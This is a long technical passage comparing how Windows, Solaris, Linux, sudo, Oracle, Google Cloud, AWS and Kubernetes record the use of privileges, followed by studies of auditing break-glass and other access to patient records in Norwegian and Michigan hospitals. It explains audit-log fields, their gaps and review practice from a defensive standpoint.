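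Windows usually doesn't write that event. Microsoft's *Audit Sensitive Privilege Use* lists backing up and restoring files among the privileges the policy covers, but Windows records these uses only if a separate setting, "Audit the use of Backup and Restore privilege", is also on. That setting is off by default. With both settings on, Windows can write an event for every file that a program backs up or restores, so a nightly backup of a million files could add a million events. The default keeps the log readable, but it also means the log omits uses of a right to read every file on the machine.

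Event 4688 records the start of a process. One of its fields, Token Elevation Type, shows how the process got its rights:

- Type 1 is a full token that Windows did not split, as with a service account or when User Account Control is off. (User Account Control is the feature that asks administrators to confirm an elevation.)
- Type 2 is an elevated token, as when an administrator chooses "Run as administrator".
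- Type 3 is a limited token, from which Windows has removed the administrative privileges.

Type 2 is a good sign of deliberate escalation, because the same user could have run the program with a limited token. But the label applies to everything the program then does. If Alice opens a text editor as administrator and reads a public file, event 4688 shows type 2 even though reading the file needed no elevation.

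Windows records event 4672 by default. Administrators have to turn on the policies that produce the other three.

### Solaris: a token for each use

Solaris is the Unix system that Sun Microsystems developed and Oracle now owns. It divides root's power into named privileges, much as Linux does with capabilities. Its audit records consist of *tokens*, each of which holds one kind of information. (They are unrelated to Windows access tokens.) Suppose Alice logs in, becomes root and reads a private file that belongs to Bob. A shortened record might look like this:

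```
header,...,open(2) - read,...
path,/export/home/bob/notes
attribute,100600,bob,staff,...
subject,alice,root,root,root,root,1210,...
use of privilege,successful use of priv,file_dac_read
return,success,3
```

The header shows the system call, a request from a program to the kernel. The path and attribute tokens identify the file, its mode and its owner. The first name in the subject token is Alice's audit identity, which stays the same after she becomes root. The second is her effective identity, root. The process number is 1210. The use-of-privilege token records `file_dac_read`, the right to read a file even when its permission bits don't allow it. The last line gives the result.

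illumos, an open-source descendant of Solaris, checks a file's permission bits first and tests `file_dac_read` only if those bits don't allow the read. A successful use-of-privilege token for a file read is therefore good evidence that the effective account needed the privilege. As with the Linux capability check, the comparison is with the root account without its special powers, not with Alice's own account.

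Solaris gives ordinary processes a *basic set* of privileges, such as the right to start another program, and normally leaves them out of its privilege-use tokens. Otherwise, almost every process would produce privilege-use records for things that any user can do.

The illumos function that passes a privilege to the audit system also sets ASU, the old accounting flag. One successful check can therefore both mark the whole process and name the privilege in the record of one system call. A companion function tests for a privilege without doing either, which avoids false marks like those Howells removed from Linux.

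Solaris 11 starts its audit service by default but initially records little more than logins and logouts. To get the record above, an administrator has to select an event class that includes file reads. That class also covers reads that need no privilege, so the reviewer has to filter the results by token.

### Linux: two identities and no privilege field

The Linux audit system usually spreads one event over several lines. Suppose an administrator has added a rule to record reads of `/etc/shadow`, whose mode on this machine is 0000. Alice, whose user ID is 1000, becomes root and displays the file. The important parts of the event would look like this:

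```
type=SYSCALL ... syscall=257 success=yes ... auid=1000 uid=0 euid=0 ... exe="/usr/bin/cat" key="shadow-read"
type=PATH ... name="/etc/shadow" ... mode=0100000 ouid=0 ogid=0 ...
```

On a 64-bit Intel or AMD machine, system call 257 opens a file. The `exe` field gives the program, and `key` is a label from the rule that selected the event. The most useful pair is `auid`, the login identity, and `euid`, the effective identity. Linux sets `auid` when a person logs in and passes it on to every process in the session. An `auid` of 1000 with an `euid` of 0 shows that someone who logged in as Alice was acting as root. Services that start at boot have no login identity, so their records can't be linked to a login this way.

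These fields show escalated rights, but they do not name a privilege or show whether the read needed one. The PATH line helps with the second question because it records the file's mode and owner at the time. In `0100000`, the first digits mark an ordinary file and the last three are its permission bits, all zero, so Alice's own account could not have read it. If she displayed `/etc/passwd` under a similar rule, the line would have `mode=0100644`, where the final 4 means that anyone may read the file.

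A reviewer can therefore apply the dependence test after the event, with Alice's ordinary account as the baseline. The superuser flag and the capability check did not allow this comparison. The result is not certain, because the record does not list Alice's groups, any additional access list on the file, or the permissions of every directory above it. But the reviewer avoids the mistake of testing an old event against today's permission bits.

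#### Capabilities gained at program start

Linux can store capabilities with a program file, so that an ordinary user who runs the program gains them. If an audit rule covers the program start, the kernel can add a BPRM_FCAPS line to the event. Suppose an administrator has given a packet-capture program CAP_NET_RAW, which allows it to read raw network traffic. The line would include:

```
type=BPRM_FCAPS ... fp=0000000000002000 ... old_pe=0000000000000000 ... pe=0000000000002000 ...
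```

The fields are hexadecimal numbers in which each bit stands for one capability. CAP_NET_RAW is capability number 13, so its value is 2¹³, or 2000 in hexadecimal. The `fp` field shows the capabilities that the file permits. The `old_pe` and `pe` fields show those in effect before and after the program started, so this process went from no capabilities to one.

This record shows exactly which right a process gained and which program conferred it. But it doesn't show whether the process used that right, because the line would be the same if the user started the packet-capture program only to read its help text. The kernel also omits the record in the most familiar case, when root starts a program and receives every capability as usual. The reviewer then has to rely on `auid` and `euid`.

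#### Recording the check itself

An administrator can also watch capability checks inside the kernel with `capable`, a tool from the BCC collection of Linux tracing programs. It attaches to the function that makes these checks and prints the time, user ID, process number, command and capability for each one. If root reads a shadow file with mode 0000, the trace should include CAP_DAC_READ_SEARCH, but opening `/etc/passwd` should not add that entry.

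This is much more detailed than PF_SUPERPRIV, the one-bit mark that Linux keeps for each process. But the tool traditionally attaches to the start of the function, before the check is complete, so a line shows that the kernel tested for a capability but not whether the process had it. In 2025, kernel developers added a fixed tracing point that also reports the result, so newer tools can separate the tests that passed from those that failed.

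The kernel sometimes checks for a capability when a process is not attempting a privileged action. For example, when a process asks for memory, the kernel may check for CAP_SYS_ADMIN to decide whether the process can use a small reserve kept for administrators. These checks are so common that the kernel marks them as not for auditing, and `capable` hides them by default. A developer who turned off this filter and assumed that a program needs every capability listed would wrongly conclude that most programs need CAP_SYS_ADMIN, one of the most powerful capabilities in Linux.

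Tracing suits a developer who wants to reduce a service's rights, but it works less well as a long-term audit trail. Its output does not name the file or other object, the tool records nothing before someone starts it, and root can stop it. On machines with SELinux, an administrator can add an `auditallow` rule to the security policy so that the system writes an audit record when SELinux allows a chosen capability. These records go to the same log as the records of surrounding system calls, so a reviewer can match the capability with the file.

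### sudo: recording the grant

`sudo` is a program that lets an authorised user run a command as another user, normally root. It does not follow the permission checks that the command causes. It records the command for which the user asked for elevation, in an entry like this:

```
alice : TTY=pts/0 ; PWD=/home/alice ; USER=root ; COMMAND=/usr/bin/cat /etc/passwd
```

The entry records the person, the terminal, the working directory, the account whose rights the command received, and the command with its arguments. A reviewer can use it to answer many questions without knowing anything about system calls. But this command did not need root, since anyone can read `/etc/passwd`. The entry would have the same form if Alice had displayed `/etc/shadow`, and `sudo` does not test whether her own account could read either file.

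A count of `sudo` entries measures how often people asked for elevation, not how often they needed it. Some people put `sudo` in front of a command out of habit, or because an earlier command failed without it.

The log can also contain too little. If Alice runs `sudo -i`, she gets a root shell, and by default `sudo` records only the start of that shell. She could then replace every password on the machine without adding another entry. Version 1.9.8, released in 2021, added an optional setting that also records commands started from that shell. Another setting records what appears on the terminal, which a reviewer can replay later. These settings help show what Alice did in her root shell, but not which of her commands needed root privilege.

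`sudo` records when a person chose to escalate and which command they intended to run, which the kernel usually cannot do. A kernel record of CAP_DAC_READ_SEARCH shows how a process got past a file's permission bits, but the `sudo` entry is more likely to show why someone started that process.

### The designs compared

| Record | Unit recorded | Privilege named? | Held, exercised or necessary | Default state | Volume |
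|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVMS privileged access | one access to an object | yes | close to necessary | off | high where mail and backups use privileges |
| Windows 4672 | one logon | yes, as a list | held | on | one event per privileged logon |
| Windows 4673 and 4674 | one service call or object operation | yes | exercised or attempted | off | often high |
| Windows 4688 | one process start | no, only the elevation type | held | off | one event per process |
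| Solaris use-of-privilege token | one system call | yes | exercised; close to necessary for file access | only for selected events, initially mainly logins | depends on the classes selected |
| Linux SYSCALL and PATH | one system call that matches a rule | no | held; a reviewer can often work out necessity for files | off until someone adds a rule | depends on the rules |
| Linux BPRM_FCAPS | one program start | yes, as a bit mask | held | off until a rule covers program starts | low |
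| Linux capability tracing | one capability check | yes | tested or exercised | off | high |
| `sudo` log | one command | no, only the target account | held | on | low |

The two default records, event 4672 and the `sudo` log, both describe rights held. They add little overhead because the system writes them only at the start of a session or command, and a session may then include thousands of file accesses. The OpenVMS record, which HP recommends last, shows most directly whether an action depended on privilege.

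A reviewer can use a low-volume record to find the relevant entries in a detailed one. On Windows, the logon ID in event 4672 identifies the 4674 events from the same session. On Linux, a `sudo` entry gives the time and user to search for in the audit log, where `auid` still identifies the person after the change to root. This works only if someone had already configured the system to log the detailed events.

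Backups are the hardest case for pre-selection because they use broad privileges on many files, and almost all of that use is legitimate. An administrator could eliminate most of the audit records by excluding only the backup account from detailed auditing. But an intruder who took over that account could then copy every file on the machine without adding a record.

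## Databases and cloud services that record which permission allowed a request

An operating-system kernel usually has a few dozen privileges and gives them to processes. Databases and cloud services check requests against a much longer list of named permissions, such as the right to drop any table or to read one storage bucket. Administrators seldom hand these out singly. They collect them in a *role* and then create a *grant*, which gives the role to a user, a group or a program. (Kubernetes and Google Cloud call this kind of grant a binding.)

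A log entry can record the permission that the software checked, the grant that satisfied the check, or both. Oracle Database and Google Cloud record the permission, Kubernetes records the grant, and Amazon Web Services (AWS) records the role that the request ran under.

The baseline is also less obvious than on Unix, where any user can read a public file without a grant. Cloud services generally deny any request that no grant allows, so almost every successful request used some permission. A reviewer has to decide which grants count as ordinary and which as extra before applying the dependence test.

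### Oracle: the system privilege behind a statement

Oracle Database has two main kinds of privilege. An *object privilege* allows an action on one object, such as reading a single table. A *system privilege* allows a type of operation, often across the whole database. System privileges with ANY in their names are especially broad. For example, DROP ANY TABLE lets a user delete tables that belong to other users.

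The audit trail in Oracle Database 9.2 already had a PRIV_USED column, which Oracle defined as the "System privilege used to execute the action". Oracle's *UNIFIED_AUDIT_TRAIL* documents a table-like view in current versions that can combine records from ordinary auditing, backups and bulk data transfers. The corresponding column in that view is SYSTEM_PRIVILEGE_USED.

An administrator can also select events to audit by privilege. Oracle's *Creating Custom Unified Audit Policies* has an example policy that captures statements requiring CREATE ANY TABLE or DROP ANY TABLE. If Alice uses DROP ANY TABLE to delete one of Bob's tables, the policy produces a record that names the privilege. It produces no record if she deletes her own table, because an owner does not need a system privilege to do that.

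This works because Oracle checks ownership and object privileges before system privileges, another case of the check-order rule. The record therefore comes close to showing that Alice's ownership and object privileges would not have been enough to allow the action. If an administrator instead audits every DROP TABLE statement, Alice's deletion of her own table also appears, but without DROP ANY TABLE in the privilege column.

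SYSTEM_PRIVILEGE_USED does not show whether Alice has the privilege directly, through a role, or through a role that contains another role. An administrator needs to know this to revoke the privilege.

#### Comparing rights granted with rights used

Oracle has a separate feature for that job, called *privilege analysis*. Oracle's *DBMS_PRIVILEGE_CAPTURE* explains its purpose as finding the privileges that users have but do not use, so that an administrator can revoke them. A typical run has four steps:

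1. A user with the CAPTURE_ADMIN role creates a policy. It can cover the whole database, particular roles, or sessions that meet a condition, such as those of one user.
2. The user enables the policy for a period, and the database collects the privileges that sessions use.
3. The user disables the policy and generates the results.
4. The administrator compares the used privileges with the unused ones.

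The results include *grant paths*, which show how a user received a privilege. Oracle's *DBA_UNUSED_PRIVS* lists the grant paths for unused privileges. If Alice has DROP ANY TABLE through a role called HR_ADMIN and never uses the privilege, the path shows the administrator that it came from that role.

Oracle recommends capturing privilege use in production and says it built the feature into the database kernel to make this possible. A test system would probably miss some of what real users do, and a production capture can also miss some if it is too short. For example, if payroll staff need a privilege only at the end of the tax year, a capture in March will list it as unused. The whole-database policy also leaves out SYS, the most powerful account.

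The list of used privileges is also worth reviewing, because a program may use a broader privilege than it needs. If a reporting program reads three tables through SELECT ANY TABLE, the analysis counts that privilege as used. The reads depend on it under the current grants, but object privileges on the three tables would be enough. Oracle's *Performing Privilege Analysis to Identify Privilege Use* recommends replacing broad privileges with narrower ones in this way, particularly the ANY privileges.

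### Google Cloud: one entry for each permission checked

A single cloud request often needs several permissions. Creating a virtual machine, for example, can involve creating a disk and connecting to a network. Google Cloud's common log format, set out in Google Cloud's *AuditLog*, therefore has a list called `authorizationInfo`. Google Cloud specifies one element for each pair of resource and permission. Part of a record for a new virtual machine might look like this:

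```json
"methodName": "v1.compute.instances.insert",
"authorizationInfo": [
  {"permission": "compute.instances.create",
   "resource": "projects/shop/zones/europe-west1-b/instances/web-7",
   "granted": true},
  {"permission": "compute.subnetworks.use",
   "resource": "projects/shop/regions/europe-west1/subnetworks/main",
   "granted": true}
]
```

Google Cloud's *Package google.cloud.audit* defines `permission` as the required permission and `granted` as whether authorization succeeded for that permission and resource. If a check fails, a reviewer can see which permission the user lacked instead of having to guess from a log with only the method name and an error code.

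The record shows which permission the request required, but not which grant gave the user that permission. Suppose Alice can create virtual machines through both a broad role on the whole project and a narrow custom role. The record would be the same if she had only one of them. To find out which grants allowed the request, a reviewer needs the access policies that were in force at the time, including any that the project inherited from the organisation above it.

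An administrator can make a grant conditional on attributes of the resource or the request. Google Cloud stores these two sets of attributes in different parts of the audit record, so a reviewer has to combine them to repeat the access decision.

Google Cloud always records administrative changes, but most of its services record ordinary reads and writes of data only if an administrator turns on Data Access logs. Without them, an account could copy a whole storage bucket without producing audit entries for those reads and writes.

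### AWS: which role, and which person

In AWS, a *role* is an identity with its own permissions, which a user, program or service can assume for a limited time. Assuming a role resembles running a command with `sudo`. The user's own permissions do not apply during the session, so it is useful to compare what the role allows with what the user could have done without it.

CloudTrail, the AWS audit service, records requests made during the session. The values below are made up for a case in which Alice assumes a role called PayrollAdmin and lists the account's storage buckets:

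| Field | Value | What a reviewer learns |
|---|---|---|
| `eventSource` | `s3.amazonaws.com` | which service received the request |
| `eventName` | `ListBuckets` | what the caller asked it to do |
| `userIdentity.type` | `AssumedRole` | that the caller was using a role |
| `userIdentity.arn` | ends in `assumed-role/PayrollAdmin/maintenance` | the role and the name of the session |
| `sessionIssuer` | role `PayrollAdmin` | where the temporary credentials came from |
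| `mfaAuthenticated` | `true` | that Alice had signed in with a second factor |
| `sourceIdentity` | `alice` | who was behind the role, if the organisation sets this field |

The CloudTrail event doesn't include the permission or the policy that allowed the request. The event name doesn't always match the permission name. For example, `ListBuckets` requires `s3:ListAllMyBuckets`. A reviewer can tell that Alice acted with the role's rights, but not whether she needed them. The event would look the same even if her own account could also list buckets.

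Several people may use PayrollAdmin, and the session name "maintenance" identifies none of them. AWS added the last field, source identity, so that administrators could find out who acted through a role, according to AWS's *How to relate IAM role activity to corporate identity*. Red Canary, a security company, tested it by assuming one role and then using that role to assume another. The source identity stayed in the log even though the second request did not specify it. Before AWS added this field, an investigator had to follow the access keys from each role to the next.

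According to AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles*, AWS does not control the value of source identity, so the customer has to control how users or the sign-in system provide it. If users can choose their own value, a user can enter someone else's name. CloudTrail also does not capture source identity when an AWS service acts on a person's behalf.

A newer field, `invokedByDelegate`, records the AWS account ID of an outside company using temporary access granted by a customer. AWS says this makes it easier to separate the company's actions from the customer's own. The ID does not identify the employee or program that made the request.

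### Kubernetes: a reason for each decision

Kubernetes runs programs on a group of machines called a *cluster*. People and programs control the cluster by sending requests to its API server. Administrators divide a cluster's resources into *namespaces*, such as one for development and one for production. Passwords and keys are usually stored in objects called Secrets.

Permissions come from role-based access control (RBAC). A RoleBinding grants a role's permissions in one namespace, while a ClusterRoleBinding grants them across the cluster. Neither can deny permissions, so a request succeeds if at least one binding allows it.

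Kubernetes records authorization decisions in two audit event annotations. According to Kubernetes' *Audit Annotations*, `authorization.k8s.io/decision` is either "allow" or "forbid", and `authorization.k8s.io/reason` gives a human-readable reason for the decision. When RBAC allows a request, the reason names the binding, the role, and the user or group that was given the role. This is more detailed than the Google Cloud record, which names only the permission.

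#### Two grants that allow the same request

Suppose Alice belongs to a group called `manager`. A sample binding from Kubernetes, `read-secrets-global`, lets everyone in that group read Secrets in any namespace. Alice also has a RoleBinding, `read-dev-secrets`, that lets her read Secrets in the `development` namespace. When she reads `db-password` in `development`, both bindings allow the request. Which one does the log record?

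According to a comment in the source code of Kubernetes (2017), the authorizer, which decides whether to allow a request, checks ClusterRoleBindings first and then RoleBindings in the requested namespace. It stops at the first match ("short circuit on match") and denies the request if it finds none.

The code does this with a loop and a small function called a visitor. modb.pro's *mac 上学习k8s系列(22)rbac 源码学习(part II)*, a walk-through of the source, reproduces the loop. It takes each ClusterRoleBinding that applies to the user and passes its rules to the visitor one at a time. When the visitor returns false, the loop ends. In outline, the visitor does this:

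```go
if ruleAllows(request, rule) {
    allowed = true
    reason = "RBAC: allowed by " + binding
    return false   // stop looking
}
return true        // try the next rule
```

The authorizer therefore reaches `read-secrets-global`, finds that it allows the request, saves the name and stops. It never looks at `read-dev-secrets`. The audit event contains:

```
authorization.k8s.io/decision: allow
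authorization.k8s.io/reason: RBAC: allowed by ClusterRoleBinding
  "read-secrets-global" of ClusterRole "secret-reader" to Group "manager"
```

The reason is accurate, because that binding was enough to allow the request. But if an administrator deleted the binding, the authorizer would check the RoleBinding and allow the same read. The table compares this with a read in `production`, where Alice has no narrower grant.

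| Secret that Alice reads | Binding in the log | If the administrator deletes only `read-secrets-global` | Does the read depend on the cluster-wide grant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `db-password` in `development` | `read-secrets-global` | allowed through `read-dev-secrets` | no |
| `db-password` in `production` | `read-secrets-global` | refused | yes |

Both events have the same reason, so a reviewer who filters on that field can't tell which read needed the cluster-wide grant. This is the *sufficient-grant problem*, in which the log records a grant that was enough to allow the request but not whether the request needed it.

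The problem is worse for anyone trimming permissions because Kubernetes checks cluster-wide bindings first, whereas Smalley's patch made the Linux file check test the narrower permission first. Alice's RoleBinding will never be logged as the reason for a read while the cluster-wide binding exists, so an administrator who removes every binding missing from the log would delete the narrow grant and keep the broad one.

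Kubernetes can stop checking once one rule allows a request, because no later rule can change the answer. The Go documentation at pkg.go.dev describes the policy rules as "purely additive". More checks would slow the API server without affecting any decision. To report every binding that would allow a request, Kubernetes would have to keep searching after it had decided. It would also need somewhere to put the result, since the interface in Kubernetes (2014) has room for only one decision and one reason string.

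If two ClusterRoleBindings both allow a request, the documented order does not determine which comes first, so the one in the log is not necessarily more important.

#### Testing the request without the broad grant

Kubernetes has a command that can supply the missing half of the dependence test. Kubernetes' *Authorization* describes `kubectl auth can-i`, which checks whether a user could perform an action without performing it. An administrator can run it as another user:

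```
kubectl auth can-i get secrets/db-password --namespace development --as alice
```

This tests Alice's username without her membership of `manager`, because the administrator has not listed that group. The check therefore excludes the cluster-wide grant. The answer for `development` is still "yes", so her read there did not depend on that grant. For `production`, the answer is "no". Adding `--as-group manager` includes the group and changes the `production` answer to "yes".

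The method is convenient here only because Alice gets the broad grant through a group and the narrow one under her own name. If both bindings named Alice directly, the administrator would need a copy of the access rules with one binding removed. The command also uses the current rules, which may have changed since the event.

#### When the reason is empty

RBAC is often one of several authorizers, and the Kubernetes API server checks them in order until one allows or denies the request. The built-in group `system:masters` bypasses RBAC. D2iQ's *How to read kube-apiserver audit logs* includes a record from August 2020 in which a member of that group lists the cluster's machines. The record's decision is "allow" and its reason is an empty string.

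A search for requests that a powerful binding allowed would miss this one, even though the user had unrestricted access to the API server. The reviewer also has to search the event's list of groups for `system:masters`. Membership in that group shows that the user held the privilege, much like an effective user ID of 0 on Linux, but it does not show whether an ordinary binding would also have let the user list the machines.

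#### Acting as another user

The `--as` option works for ordinary requests too. If Carol, an administrator, lists Secrets with `--as dave`, the API server first checks whether Carol may impersonate Dave, which requires permission for the `impersonate` verb. It then checks whether Dave may list the Secrets.

The audit event has Carol in the `user` field and Dave in `impersonatedUser`, so a reviewer can recover both identities, as with the login and effective IDs on Linux. The decision and reason apply to Dave's access and don't identify the grant that allowed Carol to act as him. That grant may well be more interesting if Dave has rights that Carol lacks.

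### Records kept away from the machine

A central log is harder for an intruder to disable than a file on the machine under attack. Root access to a virtual machine does not give control over CloudTrail. An AWS user with the right permission can stop a CloudTrail trail, but CloudTrail, unlike process accounting, records the request to stop it.

Kubernetes offers less protection by default, because the API server records no audit events until an administrator supplies an audit policy. It can then write the events to a file or send them to an external service. If the file is on the API server's disk, anyone who gains root access to that server can alter or delete it.

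Central records also cover only requests made through the service's own interface. CloudTrail can show that Alice started a virtual machine, but not that she later logged in to it and read the password file. To see that, a reviewer needs the machine's operating-system log and has to match the role session in CloudTrail with a local account in that log. If a whole team uses the same role and the same local account, neither log identifies the person unless the organisation has set an identifier such as source identity.

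In Kubernetes, this gap can hide an escalation. Suppose Bob may create *pods*, the units in which Kubernetes runs programs, but may not read Secrets. According to the Kubernetes authorization guide, someone with Bob's rights can mount any Secret in the namespace into a pod. Bob creates a pod with the Secret `db-password` mounted as a file, and his program reads the file. The audit log shows that Bob created a pod and which binding allowed it, but not that his program read the password, because the program sends no request to the API server when it reads the file. If the audit policy records only metadata, the event also omits the pod's contents, so a reviewer cannot tell from it which Secret Bob mounted.

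## What reviewers have learned from logs of privileged access

Organisations often log privileged actions because a rule requires it. One example is *Log Use of Privileged Functions*, control AC-6(9) in SP 800-53, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalogue of security controls. The full requirement is "Log the execution of privileged functions." NIST explains that authorised users may misuse these functions deliberately or by accident, that outsiders who have taken over an account may also misuse them, and that logging and analysing the functions' use is "one way to detect such misuse". NIST includes the control in its default sets for moderate-impact and high-impact systems.

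AC-6(9) leaves nearly everything else to the organisation, including which functions count as privileged and what each record contains. Either a `sudo` log of rights held or an OpenVMS record of rights needed would seem to satisfy it. Another control in the catalogue, AU-6, requires organisations to review their audit records but lets them choose how often to do so and what counts as unusual activity. An agency could therefore comply with AC-6(9) while collecting far more entries than anyone could read. Windows can produce that many during a single night's backup.

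Hospitals rely on reviewing access logs more than most organisations do, so they are a good place to see how such review works in practice. The draft European edition of ISO 27789, a standard for audit trails in electronic health records, describes log analysis as the primary means of access control in unforeseen or emergency cases.

### Overrides in Norwegian hospitals

Hospital staff sometimes need a patient record that their ordinary rights don't cover, for example when a patient arrives unconscious in a department that has never treated them. Many record systems let staff override the limit, usually after giving a reason, and log each override. This is called *break-glass* access, after the glass on a fire alarm. In *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, a Norwegian master's thesis on access control for patient records, Hystad (2014) writes that health care allows access by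 default when in doubt, whereas most safety-critical systems, such as railway signalling and nuclear plants, refuse it.

A break-glass log is close to ideal by the dependence test. If the system offers an override only after the ordinary rules have refused a request, every successful override depended on elevated privilege, and the reviewer doesn't have to work out which accesses needed it.

Røstad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a Norwegian hospital record system that made extensive use of such exceptions. The system called an override an "actualization". In a single month, staff made more than 295,000 of them. About 43% of the 12,258 users overrode the rules at least once, and they reached the records of about 54% of 99,352 patients in this way. (The last figure is a share of patients, so it does not mean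 that 54% of all accesses were overrides.)

Røstad and Edsberg concluded that overrides were too frequent and widespread to count as exceptions, and that nobody could feasibly audit the log for misuse. At one minute per entry, reviewing a month of overrides would take about 4,900 hours, or a month of full-time work for about 30 people. A minute would often not be enough, because many of the reasons staff gave, such as stock phrases, were uninformative.

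A record can identify privilege-dependent actions almost perfectly and still be of little use for finding misuse. In this case, the baseline rules left out much of the ordinary work, so staff had to escalate to do it, and any improper accesses were mixed in with hundreds of thousands of routine ones. The log was more useful as evidence about the rules. When nearly half the users need an override in a month, the organisation should probably widen the baseline rules before hiring more reviewers.

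According to Hystad, Norwegian health authorities began calling in 2001 for *decision-based access*, in which a recorded decision to treat a patient opens the record to the staff involved. *Fact sheet 14*, a guide for the Norwegian health sector, explains that access depends on a staff member's concrete involvement with the patient, not just their job. The system may automatically record medical care, the standard condition for access. Staff who grant themselves access on grounds of necessity must justify it in writing, and the organisation must follow up each case as a departure from normal procedure.

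A simulation in *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, a report from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, compared decision-based access with traditional role-based access at a fictional hospital. Under role-based access, a large hospital could not feasibly audit its entire override log, and checking even a few percent of the entries was a very large job. The report predicted that decision-based access would improve this and reduce the time staff spent unblocking records.

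Hystad surveyed users and system administrators and took reports from the database of a hospital trust that used decision-based access. Staff still had to use exceptions extensively to protect patients, and the trust did not systematically follow up the long logs that resulted. Participants' suggestions included more training, access rules that better fit treatment processes, and exceptions that are easier to use. Easier exceptions would help staff but could well lengthen the log.

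### Sorting accesses by explanation

If reviewers can't read every log entry, software might remove those where the reason for access is obvious. Fabbri and LeFevre (2011) tried this at the University of Michigan Health System in *Explanation-Based Auditing*. Their data covered all accesses to patient records, including those where no one had overridden a limit. Each entry listed the time, user, patient and action.

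They considered explaining each access by naming the rule that allowed it, as Kubernetes does in its audit reason, but rejected this because hospitals find detailed rules hard to maintain. Residents and medical students can change departments as often as once a week, and a rule that is too strict can interfere with care. Hospitals therefore let many more people open a record than have a reason to, so a patient learns very little from the name of the rule. They also thought asking staff to type a reason each time would be a large burden.

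Their method looks for the reason elsewhere in the hospital's database. An *explanation template* is a query that links the patient in a log entry to the user who opened the record. For example, this query finds accesses by a doctor with whom the patient had an appointment:

```sql
SELECT log.entry_id, appointments.date
FROM log JOIN appointments
  ON appointments.patient = log.patient
 AND appointments.doctor = log.user;
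```

Without the second condition, Alice's appointment with one doctor would explain an access by anyone in the hospital. Software can turn each result into a sentence that a patient or compliance officer can check, such as "Alice had an appointment with Dr Dave".

Fabbri and LeFevre studied a log of about 4.5 million accesses in one week, by 12,000 users to the records of 124,000 patients. They started with four templates for explaining an access. The first three applied if the patient had an appointment with the user, had visited the user, or had a document in the record that the user produced. The fourth applied if the user had opened the same record before. Together these explained 90% of accesses.

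Most of that came from the fourth template. When Fabbri and LeFevre looked only at each user's first access to a patient, the other three templates explained about 11%. This matters for finding misuse, because a repeat access is only as legitimate as the first one. If a nurse opens a neighbour's record out of curiosity on Monday and again on Tuesday, the fourth template will treat the first access as an explanation for the second.

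Many first accesses had no explanation because appointments usually name only the doctor, while nurses and other colleagues also open the record. The hospital's department codes did not solve this, since a doctor and a nurse who worked together could have different codes. Fabbri and LeFevre inferred the working groups from the log itself:

1. For each patient, give every user who opened the record a score of 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of users who opened it.
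2. For each pair of users, multiply their two scores for every patient they share, and add up the results.
3. Put users with strong links into the same group.

The method links people who open the same record. A record opened by only two people adds 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 to the link between them, while one opened by ten people adds 1/100 to the link between each pair, because a record that many people open is weak evidence of who works with whom. The method found 33 top-level groups, one of which clearly matched the cancer centre. Another matched psychiatric care and included medical students, some of whom were on rotation there that week.

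Fabbri and LeFevre built the groups from the first six days and tested them on the seventh. With groups added, the templates explained over 94% of that day's accesses. In a further test, they used software to search for templates and added laboratory, medication and radiology records. The table gives the results for first accesses on the seventh day. The last column excludes patients with no events in the data.

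| Link between patient and user | First accesses explained | Explained where the patient had a recorded event |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, such as an appointment with that user | 34% | 42% |
| Longer, typically through two kinds of event | 51% | 65% |
| Longer still, through a working group | 73% | 89% |

A bad explanation can still account for a high percentage of accesses. When Fabbri and LeFevre put every user in the hospital into one group, a patient's event with one user explained any other user's access to that patient's record, and this accounted for 81% of the seventh day's first accesses. They therefore also measured precision, the share of explained accesses that were real, after adding an equal number of fake accesses that each paired a random user with a random patient. Precision was about 93% with the top-level groups and the original data, but it fell to 66% when they added the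 laboratory, medication and radiology records.

Even the better figure probably overstates how well the method would catch misuse. A random user and a random patient seldom have any connection, but people who snoop often look up people they know or famous people. An employee who opens a colleague's record may be in the same working group as the colleague's doctor, and the template would then supply an innocent explanation. Fabbri and LeFevre did not test their templates on known cases of misuse.

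A missing explanation also does not show that an access was improper. The vascular access service had the most unexplained accesses of any department. Its nurses help with intravenous lines across the hospital, and the data do not record each request. The method also leaves far too many entries to read by hand, even though it reduces the number by a factor of about 17. An average day in the Michigan log had about 640,000 accesses, so if 6% had no explanation, reviewers would face nearly 39,000 entries a day.

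Later work used more sources to explain accesses. Fabbri and LeFevre (2012), in *Explaining accesses to electronic medical records using diagnosis information*, used patients' diagnoses to look for a clinical or operational reason for each access. In Finland, Ristimäki and Pätsi worked on software for the South Ostrobothnia Hospital District that uses event logs to check, after an access, whether the employee had a treatment relationship with the patient.

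Many hospitals instead search for patterns that seem risky, such as an employee opening the record of a relative or co-worker. These rules target the people staff are likely to be curious about, but Hedda, Malin and colleagues (2018) noted in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Auditing Rules for Electronic Health Record Systems* that researchers had done little to establish whether such rules find inappropriate behaviour. The two methods would work better together, since opening a co-worker's record with no clinical explanation is more suspicious than either fact alone.

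### Optimistic security and its conditions

Break-glass access is an example of a more general idea that Dean Povey called *optimistic security* in a 1999 paper, *Optimistic Security: A New Access Control Paradigm*. Fixed rules cannot anticipate every emergency, so Povey proposed that a system should presume that some requests outside the ordinary rules are legitimate. The system allows the action at once and records it. An administrator later reviews the action and undoes its effects if it was unreasonable.

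This moves the main decision from before the action to after it, and it works only if three conditions hold:

- Someone reviews the record.
- The record identifies the person who acted.
- The organisation can reverse the damage.

The Norwegian evidence is discouraging on the first condition, since Hystad found no systematic follow-up of overrides. Without review, requiring an override adds little more than a click to getting access. Reviewers may not need to read every entry. Even a small random sample might deter staff who know that they could be asked about any override, but there has to be a real chance of being asked. Elsewhere, according to Fabbri and LeFevre, hospitals commonly examined their logs by hand after a complaint or watched the records of well-known patients. Both practices leave out ordinary patients who never learn that someone opened their records.

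The second condition is easier to meet, as long as each person has an account and uses only that one. It fails if a ward shares a login or someone leaves a workstation unlocked. It also fails if administrators share a root password or a cloud role, unless the system keeps a separate identity such as `auid` on Linux.

The third condition, reversibility, depends on the kind of action. If a user wrongly changes an address in a database, an administrator can restore the old value. A changed drug dose is reversible only until a nurse gives the drug. Reading can't be reversed, because nobody can make a person forget what they have read. Most break-glass access is for reading information, so it almost always fails this condition.

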